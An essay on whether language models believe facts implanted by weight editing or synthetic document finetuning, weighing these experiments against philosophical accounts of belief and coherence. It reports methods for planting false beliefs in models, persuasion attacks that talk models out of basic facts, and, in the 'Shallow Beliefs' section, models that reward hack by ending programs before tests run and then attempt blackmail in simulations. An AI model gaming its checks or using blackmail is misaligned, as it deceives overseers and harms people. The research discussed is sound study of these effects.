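Model editing bears on the argument because ROME changes one association in a matrix that stores many. Two facts may share all the weights of such a matrix, but if their keys are at right angles, an edit can change one without affecting the other, which makes them functionally discrete. Comparing two networks weight by weight, as Ramsey, Stich and Garon did, would not reveal this. Real keys overlap, so the separation is a matter of degree, but single ROME edits had little effect on facts about similar subjects.

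Asking which stored fact caused an answer can also make sense. If an edited model still places the Tower in France, researchers can disable a suspected shortcut and see whether the answer changes, much as Ju and colleagues did.

Storing many propositions in the same weights does not rule out discrete states. But ROME can separately change only an association between a name and an answer, which is less than a belief. Propositional modularity requires a state that someone can change by itself and whose consequences change with it. For example, a man who forgets that his keys are in the refrigerator also stops going there to get them.

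### Implanting a fact with documents

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) implants a false claim without looking for a particular place in the model to edit. Researchers use a language model to write thousands of documents that take the claim for granted, then train another model on them as if they were ordinary text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared SDF with prompting and AlphaEdit to see which makes an implanted fact behave most like the model's own knowledge. They call the degree of this similarity belief depth, and their tests for it were inspired by philosophers including Dennett.

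They implanted 24 false claims, mostly one at a time, in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The claims came in four kinds:

| Kind | Example | Conflict with what the model knows |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | None in the training text |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Contradicts reports of one event |
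| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Contradicts technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic knowledge |

An Eiffel Tower that has always stood in Rome would presumably count as egregious.

For each claim, there was a story several paragraphs long, with background, supporting evidence and some implications. The three methods used it differently:

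- **Prompting.** Claude wrote 20 system prompts, which are instructions placed before the conversation, to make the claim as convincing as possible. The researchers kept the most effective one.
- **AlphaEdit.** They split the story into single-sentence claims, rephrased each one as a subject whose object should change, and had AlphaEdit make the changes.
- **SDF.** They generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, including news articles, academic papers and textbooks. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned the model with LoRA. Each synthetic document began with a marker that the model did not learn to produce, which made it less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

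### Using the claim in other tasks

The first measure, generality, covers much of what ripple tests cover, but with more open-ended tasks. One implanted claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe temperature safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. The maintenance estimate depends on the claim only indirectly, because hotter ovens wear out sooner. The researchers used another model to classify each answer as a better fit for the false claim or the truth, and discarded ambiguous answers.

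Prompted models and models trained with SDF both used the claims widely, except for egregious claims in the practical tasks. AlphaEdit did badly on all three kinds of task. The scores for events after the knowledge cutoff are less informative, because even the unedited model often chose the false version. The researchers had picked surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, so the false claim that nothing had happened was more plausible.

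### Defending the claim under challenge

Prompting and SDF differed on the second measure, robustness. In one test, a system prompt told the model that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false and that it should answer from common sense. In others, the model had to find the errors in a passage that assumed the claim, or defend its answer against another model over four turns.

In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected a constitutional amendment that would have removed protections for abortion rights, but in one implanted story it passed by 52 to 48 percent. After the warning about false fine-tuning, the model trained with SDF still answered that the amendment had passed, while the prompted model and the AlphaEdit model gave the true result. In the debate, the SDF model kept defending the story, but the prompted model eventually conceded that its account was "indeed problematic".

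SDF claims mostly survived, apart from egregious ones. Prompted models generally stopped asserting their claims much more often, and AlphaEdit models also did poorly. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. This closely fits Schwitzgebel's description of in-between believing.

One alternative explanation is that SDF teaches a model to pretend that the claims are true. Slocum and colleagues tested this by telling an unedited model to pretend. It did well on direct questions but badly when told to scrutinize its answers. It also dropped many of the claims when a false answer would cause harm, whereas SDF models kept acting on the subtle claims and on those about past events.

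Extra reasoning made little difference either. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, on six of the claims and had it write up to about 1,200 tokens of critical reasoning. The model changed its position during this reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases.

Holding on to a claim is an odd test of belief, though, because beliefs should respond to evidence. SDF models often changed their answers when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. But the unedited model was about as easily swayed by a search result supporting the falsehood, so the experiment is better evidence of how far the model trusts search results than of whether it revises beliefs properly.

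SDF claims depart further from the belief role in how they form. Replacing the people and institutions in the documents with more or less credible ones made little difference. Even a notice at the top of every document, warning that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, weakened only the egregious claims. When asked, the model could identify such documents as untrustworthy. In commonsense psychology, *trustworthy* reports tend to produce beliefs, and a person who read 40,000 articles labelled as fabrications would not normally believe them.

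### What the probes add

For the third measure, Slocum and colleagues trained a linear probe on 200 multiple-choice questions to distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's activations, then applied it to the implanted claims. After either prompting or SDF, the probe tended to classify the false claim as true and the real fact as false, except for the most egregious claims.

The prompted models passed this test even though they gave up many of the same claims when challenged. The probe therefore doesn't distinguish what a model believes from what it accepts for the length of a conversation. This supports Herrmann and Levinstein's warning that a probe can be accurate for the wrong reason.

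In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims together in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They then searched for any linear probe that could tell false claims from true ones, even for a claim it had not been trained on. Such probes detected most of the false claims, missing only SDF claims of the most plausible kinds: all of those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

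Slocum and colleagues do not treat a probe's ability to detect an implanted fact as proof that the model disbelieves it. Their synthetic documents used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web text, and a probe could pick up traces of that difference. On Dennett's or Schwitzgebel's view, the probes could at most help predict behaviour in untested situations.

### Were the consequences taught?

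The implanted stories included implications, so a model could pass the generality tests by recalling a consequence instead of inferring it. In one story, traders unconsciously prefer prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. The story also had an invented researcher discovering this in 2018, high-frequency trading firms already using the finding, and one hedge fund improving its predictions by 23 percent.

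In a test, the SDF model was then asked to improve a high-frequency trading algorithm. It cited the researcher and added the Fibonacci effect to the code. When asked whether a finance degree should include more psychology, it recommended this and repeated the hedge fund's 23 percent figure. Applying the story to new tasks is part of guiding action, but the main inference was already in the story.

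The published estimates for another question show how hard inference is to measure here. The models had to estimate the tuition revenue of certain graduate programmes in psychology and finance. The SDF model's estimate was $66 million, the prompted model's was $23 million and the AlphaEdit model's was $23.4 million. The last two are almost the same, although the prompted model mentioned the Fibonacci effect and the AlphaEdit model didn't. An answer can therefore fit the implanted story by mentioning it, even if the claim doesn't affect the estimate. A single set of answers can't show how often this happens.

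The effect of varied documents also has two explanations. With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, using more kinds of document barely changed the answers to direct questions but greatly improved generality. Slocum and colleagues conclude that varied documents force the model to integrate the claim with its other knowledge. But varied documents probably also state more of the claim's consequences. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to remove every mention of a consequence from the documents and then test whether the model still infers it.

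Some results are hard to explain by teaching alone. The model that had learned the false law of gravity also changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars, although the documents may have covered this too. Models trained only on English documents gave the implanted answers equally often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, unlike the edited models that Qin and colleagues tested in two languages. But the translated questions were direct, so they test how widely the model can recall the claim, not what it infers.

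Being taught the consequences does not make SDF claims unlike a model's own knowledge, because ordinary training text also states many of a fact's consequences, so a model need not infer them. SDF's advantage is therefore fair when testing whether implanted facts resemble the model's original ones. Shi's two-hop tests are more informative about whether a model works out what follows from a new fact.

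### Did AlphaEdit get a fair test?

AlphaEdit was built to replace one object with another, but the stories rarely have that form. After the researchers split up the Kansas story, for example, a sentence such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" no longer showed which amendment it was about. Adding the missing context caused another problem, because after a long introduction, the subject's key also encodes much of the sentence. Slocum and colleagues tried different wordings and many rewrites per claim, but more rewrites did not consistently help.

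The two methods also used very different material. SDF trained models on about 20 million tokens of connected text about one claim, whereas AlphaEdit received a list of sentences. The researchers developed their SDF procedure on Llama 3 70B, the model on which it worked best. Some other model families scored about 20 percent lower on the harder direct questions.

In Shi's experiments, models given a single, simple edit with AlphaEdit could often use the new fact in a further step. The poor results on Slocum and colleagues' stories are therefore good evidence that AlphaEdit can't implant a complicated narrative, but much weaker evidence about simple edits, such as changing the Eiffel Tower's location.

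### A belief that doesn't affect later learning

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a model that passed the tests of belief depth but did not behave as the belief would lead one to expect. Their case involves reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is checked, for instance by ending a program before its tests run. Models that learn to do this through reinforcement learning sometimes become misaligned in other ways, and may attempt blackmail or frame a colleague in simulated scenarios. Telling the model during training that the exploits are acceptable can prevent the wider misalignment, presumably because the model then has no reason to treat hacking as a sign of bad character.

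Jose and Stastny tried to implant the same idea in advance. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents describing reward hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses. The model endorsed the idea when asked, applied it in related tasks and defended it in debate. They then taught it to reward hack on 103 coding problems with faulty tests.

The model became misaligned anyway. The four training runs with documents ended between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined score from 0 to 1, while five runs with neither documents nor a reassuring prompt ended between 0.25 and 0.36. Runs with the prompt scored about the same as models that never learned to hack. Prompting was the shallower method in Slocum and colleagues' tests, but here the prompt, not the implanted belief, changed what the model learned.

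Jose and Stastny think SDF is good at creating new associations but unreliable at overriding old ones, such as the link between cheating and bad character. In another experiment, they used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical positions, and the models adopted those positions after learning to hack.

We have no common-sense expectations about how a belief should affect reinforcement learning, so this may not be a missing part of the belief role. The implanted idea was also partly a value judgment, unlike the location of a tower. But the result is awkward for interpretationists, who attribute beliefs because they predict what a system will do. The model seemed to believe that reward hacking was harmless, yet it changed as one would expect if it thought reward hacking was wrong.

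### Adding one belief and leaving the rest alone

The man who forgot only where his keys were is an example of a single belief changing by itself, which SDF often fails to achieve. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) show that SDF can make a model believe things the documents never mention. They trained Qwen3-14B on documents describing models with unusual habits, such as promoting animal welfare. Afterwards, the model gave Harry Potter a 55 percent chance of being real, up from 1 percent. They call this reality drift.

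They reduced the drift by training on a different version of the model. Developers first train a base model on a large body of text and then give it further training as an assistant. Researchers usually apply SDF to the finished assistant. Nutter and colleagues applied it to the base model, recorded how each weight changed, and added those changes to the assistant:

> grafted weights = assistant weights + change learned on the base model

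With this method, called grafting, the probability for Harry Potter was 25 percent. On five false claims, grafting implanted the belief slightly less strongly than ordinary SDF (82 versus 93 on a 100-point scale), but it avoided 73 percent of the drift toward believing in invented things.

The marker that Slocum and colleagues put on their documents has a similar effect. In one Qwen3-14B model, it cut the average probability given to famous fictional entities from 52 to 26 percent, so their own models may have drifted less. However, such markers also weakened the habits the training was meant to instil.

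Grafting gives some support to propositional modularity. Researchers can train a change on one model, add it to another and get most of the belief with less disturbance to the rest. The change can also be very simple. Slocum and colleagues found that LoRA training restricted to rank-one changes could implant claims strongly if it made ten passes through the documents. ROME's update to a matrix is also rank one, so rank alone can't explain its narrow effects. The two methods differ in how they choose the change and how much text about the claim they use to choose it.

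However, a change to the weights that installs a belief is not necessarily the belief itself. The change may work only in combination with the weights it leaves unchanged, just as a new clause can alter what an entire contract requires. A defender of the whole-model view can therefore accept that beliefs can be changed separately without accepting that each one is a separate state.

### Does one degree of belief predict a model's answers?

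If believing something means being predictable in a certain way, researchers can measure how well the prediction works. Smolin and Wilder did this for nine language models and three kinds of uncertain question: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher result. They used 500 cases of each kind and asked for 16 different responses to each case, of which three were probability estimates and 13 were decisions, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet.

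They assume that a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 responses to a case, and they interpret it as the model's degree of belief. For each decision *j*, the probability that the model says yes is

> logit Pr(yes to *j*) = *α*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ · logit(*z*)

Here logit(*p*) is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is zero when *p* is one half. The number *β*ⱼ must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Suppose *α* and *β* are both 2. The model is then equally likely to say yes or no when *z* is about 0.27. It says yes 8 percent of the time when *z* is 0.1 and 88 percent when *z* is 0.5.

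The formulas must be simple because a single number could encode any behaviour if the rule for decoding it were complicated enough. Smolin and Wilder estimated *α* and *β* from some cases. In new cases, they inferred *z* from one group of responses and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80 to 95 percent of comparisons correctly, where guessing would get half. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one made no detectable improvement.

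Weaker models were much less predictable and responded differently to equivalent decisions. Someone who will act on any probability above one third should also accept a bet that wins two points or loses one, but the weaker models often required a higher probability for the bet. This difference had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

This is good evidence that capable models meet an interpretationist standard for some beliefs, at least about questions like these. But each case concerned one unknown, so the experiment did not test whether a model combines two beliefs to reach a third. It also supplied the relevant information in the prompt rather than by editing weights. One could apply the same method to an edited model to test whether a new location for the Tower shifts the model's estimates, bets and travel advice together.

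### Which whole has the belief?

The "whole model" could mean the weights, which are the same in every conversation, or the weights together with the text of one conversation. To compare these, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. On average, about half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences in the reasoning the model had written. So when a model reasons before answering, a belief may belong partly to the conversation.

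Sutradhar and Roger rely on this possibility in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (2026). They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about as many as 10,000 false claims, each document preceded by its claim in a special field of the prompt. They then filled that field with claims the model had never seen. They counted a response as showing belief if the model acted on the claim without mentioning the prompt. This happened in 9 percent of responses to simple questions before training, 65 percent after training on 100 claims and 86 percent after training on 10,000.

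The measure is strict in one way, since a person can believe something and still say where she read it. Before training, the model often went along with a claim but almost always named its source. Much of the increase therefore comes from the model no longer naming the source. The trained model also gave in to a sceptical user more readily than models trained with SDF on the same claim. Further training that rewarded the model for not citing the prompt raised the scores, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that this made their measure less trustworthy.

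In these experiments, the prompt supplies the content and the weights supply a general tendency to treat whatever is in that field as true, so neither is a good candidate for the belief on its own. Yet the content is about as discrete as Ramsey, Stich and Garon could require, because a researcher can replace one sentence and leave everything else unchanged.

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) look for beliefs within a single conversation. For example, they told models that, according to the BBC, the capital of France is New York, and measured how easily they could decode "Paris" and "New York" from the activations while the model reasoned. Strengthening one of these representations steered the final answer toward it in 67 to 85 percent of cases. They count both representations as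 competing beliefs, but we would ordinarily say that a person torn between two answers has not yet made up her mind.

The whole-model view allows that internal states like these cause a model's answers, but denies that any of them is the belief. So far this is easy to defend, because changing such a state has mostly changed one answer at a time. It would be harder to defend if researchers found a small state that, when changed, also changed the answers about the country, the river and the hotel.

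## The view that the test demands too much coherence

A woman who knows that her friend has moved to Rome may still post his birthday card to his old address in Paris. Nobody would conclude that she doesn't believe he has moved. People often miss the consequences of what they believe, so expecting an edited model to update the consequences of a changed belief may hold it to a standard that no believer meets. Scoring is also a problem, because it is unclear what follows from many edits.

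### How rational a believer has to be

Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, asks how much logical ability a creature needs to have beliefs. He rejects both extreme answers. One is the assent theory, on which an agent believes whatever statements it would affirm. Such an agent need not infer anything from its beliefs or act on them, so knowing them would help us predict only what it will affirm.

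At the other extreme, an ideal believer makes every sound inference that, according to its own beliefs, would help it get what it wants. No finite creature can do this. Many people have wanted to know whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, follows from the axioms of arithmetic. Their failure to find out doesn't show that they reject the axioms.

Cherniak's own condition requires a believer to make some of these useful inferences, but not necessarily all. Suppose we credit someone with the beliefs that the dam will break if it rains and that it is raining. She lives below the dam and wants to survive. If she never drew useful conclusions, such as that the dam will break, the supposed beliefs would have no effect on what she did, and Cherniak would deny that she had them.

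The efficacy score on CounterFact is close to a test for belief as the assent theory defines it, since it measures only whether the model prefers the new answer to the old one. Ripple tests rightly require more, but an edited model that draws a few of the right conclusions already satisfies Cherniak's condition as worded. Dennett had asked how to choose a standard below perfection, and Cherniak answers that it depends on the particular creature's psychology, including how hard it finds each inference and how its memory works.

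The nearest equivalent for a language model is a control like Shi's, which compares the conclusions a model draws from an edited fact with those it drew from its original facts. By that standard, AlphaEdit nearly passes on questions that start from the edited subject, but models edited by fine-tuning fall short by more than their limited reasoning ability explains.

### Beliefs in separate compartments

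People sometimes miss very easy inferences too. *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* (Cherniak, 1983) describes a man named Smith who checks whether a gasoline tank is empty by looking inside with a lit match. Smith knows that a flame can ignite gasoline and that his match has a flame. Cherniak suggests that Smith stores the first belief in memory with ways of starting fires and the second with sources of light. Smith needs light, so he doesn't connect the two beliefs.

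Cherniak therefore applies two standards. Beliefs in long-term memory can stay unconnected for years and still be beliefs. But once someone has two such beliefs in mind, we expect her to draw the obvious conclusion, and if she doesn't, we start to doubt that she had both in mind.

Lewis, whose functional account of belief the test is based on, reported a similar failure of his own. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), he recalls that he used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true. He explains that his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments that were active in different situations, and that no fragment contained all three. Once he put them together, he concluded that both ran roughly northeast-southwest.

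An edited model could be in a similar state. One fragment would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome and be active when the text names the Tower, while another would place it in Paris and be active when a question describes it without naming it. If so, the edited site could contribute to a real belief that is active in only some situations.

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, argue that to explain someone's behaviour we have to specify both what information she has and the conditions under which she can access it. Rayo and Elga, in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, build a theory of rational choice on this idea. They represent one state of mind by several sets of degrees of belief, each tied to a condition of choice. On this theory, a rational person need not know everything that follows from her beliefs, but she must be logically competent and should often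 reason in ways that make her mind more unified.

Fragmentation explains ripple failures better when a question describes the Tower without naming it. When a question does name the Tower, the fragment that places it in Rome should be active. Yet in the experiment by He and colleagues, GPT-J still missed most two-hop questions of this kind after ROME edits.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a similar difficulty about people. A bad chess player considers the rules and the positions of the pieces but still chooses the worse of two moves. He doesn't seem to have overlooked any of this information, so the fault must lie in his reasoning. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* also distinguishes fragmentation from a rival explanation of why people miss what follows from their beliefs. Weak reasoning probably explains some of GPT-J's failures, since the unedited model missed more than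 half of the questions in MQuAKE.

### Using information after a correction

Some human failures look even more like ripple failures. In experiments that Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published in 1994, people read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. According to an early message, a closet had contained paint and gas cylinders. According to a later correction, the closet had been empty. Readers generally remembered the correction, but when they had to explain details of the fire, such as explosions, many still mentioned the paint or the gas. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

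These readers could state the new fact but kept reasoning from the old one. If people can do this and still believe the correction, then an edited model that outputs "Rome" as the Eiffel Tower's city but "the Seine" as the river beside it could also believe that the Tower is in Rome.

However, two differences weaken the comparison. The correction removed a cause of the fire without supplying another, while an edit to the Tower's location supplies a new one, Rome. Readers relied less on the retracted information when they received an alternative explanation. The questions about the fire were also open-ended, so a reader who mentioned the paint may have been guessing at a plausible story. A question about the Tower's country has a definite answer, and the model needs only one further fact to find it.

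### What would be true if the Tower were in Rome?

The second objection concerns what the model ought to infer. The statement "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" leaves open how the Tower got there. Engineers might have moved it from Paris, or Gustave Eiffel's company might have built it in Rome.

| Question | If engineers moved it | If it was always in Rome |
|---|---|---|
| Which country is it in? | Italy | Italy |
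| Which river runs through its city? | The Tiber | The Tiber |
| Where should a visitor book a hotel? | Rome | Rome |
| Where did it stand in 1900? | Paris | Rome |
| What stands on its old site in Paris? | Perhaps nothing | It has no old site there |
| Why did the company build it? | For the 1889 world's fair in Paris | Unclear |
| Is it a symbol of France? | Possibly still | Probably not |

The first three answers are the same in both stories, but the others depend on which story is true. A triple such as (Eiffel Tower, is in the city of, Rome) does not specify which story is true, but a set of synthetic documents could, either by describing the move or by giving the Tower a different history.

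The philosopher W. V. Quine compared our beliefs to a field of force that touches experience only at its edges. A conflict at the edge forces changes further in, because the beliefs are logically connected. In his later image of a web of belief, some beliefs are more central and harder to give up, but none is beyond revision. So one could keep the belief that the Tower is in France by changing enough other beliefs, for example by deciding that Rome is in France.

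Cherniak objects that actual belief systems do not readjust as smoothly as Quine's picture implies. Years before penicillin was discovered, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in bacterial cultures and that bacteria are not growing in a clear spot, but they did not consider that mould might release something that stops bacteria. Cherniak compares human belief to a quilt of fairly independent patches.

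The AGM theory of belief revision, published in 1985 by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, formalizes the choice between possible changes. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes all their logical consequences. To accept a sentence that contradicts this set, the agent first gives up enough beliefs to remove the conflict, then adds the new sentence and everything that follows from it and the remaining beliefs.

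Suppose the agent believes that the Tower is in Paris, that Paris is in France, that Rome is in Italy, and that no building is in two cities or two countries. It then has to accept that the Tower is in Rome. It can give up its belief that the Tower is in Paris and its conclusion that the Tower is in France, and infer that the Tower is in Italy. But it would be just as consistent to give up the belief that Rome is in Italy and keep the conclusion that the Tower is in France. To prefer the first option, the agent has to rank its beliefs by how much it would lose by giving each one up.

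In this example the ranking is easy, because so much else depends on Rome being in Italy. Choosing between the two histories of the Tower is much harder. The story in which engineers moved it preserves the history of Paris up to the move but adds a huge project that nobody reported, while the other story changes more than a century of history. The AGM theory also doesn't help with the first objection, since its agents draw every logical consequence of their beliefs.

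### Problems with specifying a correct edit

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, list twelve open problems, several of which support this objection. One is that new information may fit many possible worlds. If Obama and Trudeau turned out to be compatriots, both might be American, Canadian or from somewhere else, and it is unclear what probability a model should then give to Obama's being American. The consequences of more drastic edits are even harder to work out. It is unclear, for example, whether a Moon made of cheese would mean that the Apollo missions brought back cheese and the public was told it was rock.

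What someone should conclude also depends on what she already believes. Seeing a green apple supports the claim that all ravens are black if the apple was the only thing in the world left to check. If billions of other objects remain unchecked, it gives almost no support. Hase and colleagues know of no earlier work on model editing that took a model's background beliefs into account when judging its answers.

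An edit also comes without context or a source, since editing methods usually receive only a prompt and the desired answer. A person who heard that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would want to know who said so, and might suspect a joke or a replica.

Probable consequences are especially hard to label. In the 2021 tests, which Peter Hase also led, a model that came to accept that a viper is a vertebrate was not supposed to change its answer about whether vipers are venomous. But the 2024 paper uses almost the same example to argue that learning an animal is a vertebrate should change how likely we think it is to be venomous, though it is hard to say by how much.

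Hase and colleagues also question whether a language model has a single set of beliefs to revise. It may instead simulate the different people who wrote its training text. An edit might then change what one simulated writer seems to believe, and a different prompt might bring out another writer whom the edit did not affect.

### Comparing an edited model with an ideal reasoner

To get around the problem of undetermined consequences, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right answers. They took people, places and relations from Wikidata and defined how some facts depend on others, so that a person's education, for example, makes certain occupations more likely. They generated 204 million tokens of text about this world and trained an 83-million-parameter transformer on it from scratch. The model learned more than 90 percent of the artificial world's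 100,000 basic facts.

The ideal reasoner for comparison follows the rules of Bayesian probability. It starts with one imaginary observation of every possible answer and adds the observations in the text:

> probability of an answer = (1 + times observed) / (number of possible answers + total observations)

Suppose there are ten possible schools, and the text says nine times that Arthur went to school A. An edit has to count as 341 observations to raise the probability of school B to 95 percent, because (1 + 341) / (10 + 9 + 341) = 0.95. The researchers gave each edit a weight of either 1,000 observations or the smallest number that reached 95 percent.

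The reasoner then works out Arthur's probable occupation by averaging over the schools he might have attended:

> P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school)

If 10 percent of people from school B and 80 percent of people from school A are architects, and Arthur now has a 95 percent chance of having attended B and a 5 percent chance of having attended A, the probability that he is an architect is 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.80, or 13.5 percent.

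The 5,000 test edits used LoRA training with rank-one changes to MLP weights, a method that other researchers had found competitive with ROME. The edited model gave the new fact essentially every time. When an edit should also have changed the most probable answer about a second fact, the model's agreement with the ideal reasoner fell from 97 percent before the edit to 1 percent after it. The average error in its probabilities rose from 0.34 to 0.59. Answers about other people hardly changed.

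A demand for perfect coherence can't explain the score of 1 percent, because the model only had to give the most probable answer. But the score supports only limited conclusions, because the model was small and its probabilities for negated and combined sentences were already incoherent before editing. The text had also stated the original occupations directly, so the model's success before editing does not show that it ever inferred an occupation from a school.

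The ideal reasoner is also an odd model of a human believer. After one edit gave Grace Stone Coates a different university, her most probable occupation was supposed to change from Hollywood producer to politician. The reasoner's formula uses what the text states about her own occupation only as part of the statistics for people from her school. That makes sense in a world where the sentences about her occupation were generated from her schooling. But a person who had read many times that Coates was a producer would reasonably keep believing it after learning that she had studied elsewhere. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that there are many ways to design the ideal reasoner, so it is again partly undetermined which consequences should follow from an edit.

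### Do norms of coherence apply to a language model?

Someone might go further and deny that a model has any obligation to be coherent. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes irrational things from arational ones. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she falls short of a standard that applies to her, while a toaster is arational because no such standard applies to it.

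They argue that a model trained only to predict text is arational. A belief is defective if it is false, but an act of imagination need not be. The internal states of a text predictor serve to help it match its training data. Even an internal model of the world would serve this purpose well if it were false but improved the predictions. So these states are not beliefs, even if they represent the world. And since the training text contradicts itself, there is no reason to expect a system trained to match it to be coherent.

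Further training can change this. When developers reward a model for being truthful, its internal states can acquire the function of being true, and they may then be beliefs. Connecting a model to the world through a camera, or training it on text chosen because it is true, might have the same effect.

For such models, Hofweber and colleagues define how strongly the model believes a proposition *p*. They ask "Is it the case that *p*?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways of saying yes and all the ways of saying no:

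> credence in *p* = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If an edited model gives a probability of 0.6 to yes and 0.2 to no when asked whether the Tower is in Rome, its credence is 0.75. Its credence that the Tower is *not* in Rome should then be 0.25, but the definition doesn't guarantee this.

An argument by the philosopher James Joyce explains why credences ought to be coherent. A set of credences can be scored by adding up their squared distances from the truth, counting a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0, so that lower scores are better. Credences of 0.7 in *p* and 0.5 in not-*p* score 0.34 if *p* is true and 0.74 if it is false. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 score 0.32 and 0.72, which is better either way. Every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that scores better whatever the facts are, so a system that aims at the truth has a reason to be coherent.

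Hofweber and colleagues argue that norms for changing one's mind in response to evidence do not yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a model. An edit changes the model from outside. But the norms for beliefs held at a single time still apply afterwards, however the model came to have those beliefs, so a model trained for truthfulness should not place the Eiffel Tower in both Rome and France.

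This argument does little to support the claim that an edited GPT-J believes the edited fact. It exempts the model from the coherence requirement only because a pure text predictor has no beliefs. A follower of Lewis could reject the requirement that beliefs aim at truth and identify beliefs only by their causes and effects. But the model would then lose its exemption, because drawing conclusions is part of the belief role whether or not any norm requires it.

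When a model trained to be truthful is inconsistent, it is hard to identify the cause. The model may be failing to be coherent, or it may be accurately reproducing inconsistent text. Hofweber and colleagues think that telling which explanation is right will probably require training models on text whose consistency researchers control.

### Basic claims under pressure

Even if coherence is too much to ask of a model, one might still expect it to hold on to its most basic claims. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They tried to talk each model into accepting that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that evolution is false, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 5.

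They offered no evidence for these claims, but appealed to friendship and trust, argued that the model only repeats its training data, and used its earlier concessions against it. A model gave way if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgment. The older models typically gave way within three to eight turns. Some newer ones resisted the appeals to friendship and explained what was wrong with the arguments, but gave way later, after conceding that they couldn't validate their own reasoning.

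The researchers found at least one successful attack for every model and claim. They counted an attack as successful if it worked in at least one of five runs, and they do not report how often attacks worked. They give conflicting accounts of whether a conversation continued after the attack first succeeded. They did not try the same conversations on people, and developers have since released newer models.

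Giving up a claim under pressure is different from failing to draw a conclusion. After GPT-4o accepted in conversation that the Earth was flat, it worked out some of the consequences, describing horizons as boundaries and ships as receding without dipping out of sight, although it may only have been playing along. The results are more relevant to the robustness tests that Slocum and colleagues applied to implanted facts. If models can be talked out of elementary arithmetic, giving up an implanted claim in a long argument does not show that the claim differs from what the model learned in training.

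### Lapses that reflection can repair

Human lapses are usually patchy, and thinking about the subject often repairs them. If someone had asked Smith whether his match could ignite the gasoline, he would have put it out. Cherniak cites the psychologist W. J. McGuire, who found that merely asking people to state their beliefs on related subjects made those beliefs more consistent. McGuire called this a Socratic effect. Cherniak thinks it is a requirement for having beliefs as well as a fact about human psychology, because if beliefs did not become more coherent when someone considered them together, nothing would keep the rest of her beliefs coherent enough to count as beliefs.

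Edited models often fail more systematically. After PMET edits, GPT-J missed nearly all of Zhang and colleagues' two-hop questions that used the edited fact in the second step, although it had often answered them correctly before. A person might occasionally forget that Picasso's country now had a different capital, but she would not miss nearly every question that described the country instead of naming it.

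Naming the subject does often activate the edit, much as a reminder would have helped Smith. The closest thing a model has to reflection is written reasoning, which helped some edited models but not others. Even when it helps, it doesn't change the weights, so the model starts the next conversation with the same division. By contrast, when Lewis worked out which way the street ran, his beliefs changed from then on.

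The objection is still a good reason not to treat each missed consequence as evidence that the model lacks the belief. But it does not explain why an edited model would fail to make almost all inferences of a kind that it could often make from its original facts.

### Tests that survive both objections

A ripple test avoids both objections if the right answer is the same in every reasonable version of the edited world, and if the model regularly draws the same kind of conclusion from facts it learned in training. The first condition rules out asking the model to name the famous tower in Paris or to say whether the Tower is a symbol of France. It also rules out many questions about probable consequences, such as a person's occupation after a change of university.

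Symmetric relations meet the first condition easily. If an edit makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince, then Prince is a sibling of Carminowe, whatever else is true of their family. The second condition needs checking, because a model may have learned a relationship only in the direction its training text stated it. If the unedited model can't name siblings in either direction, its failure after the edit is weak evidence about the edit.

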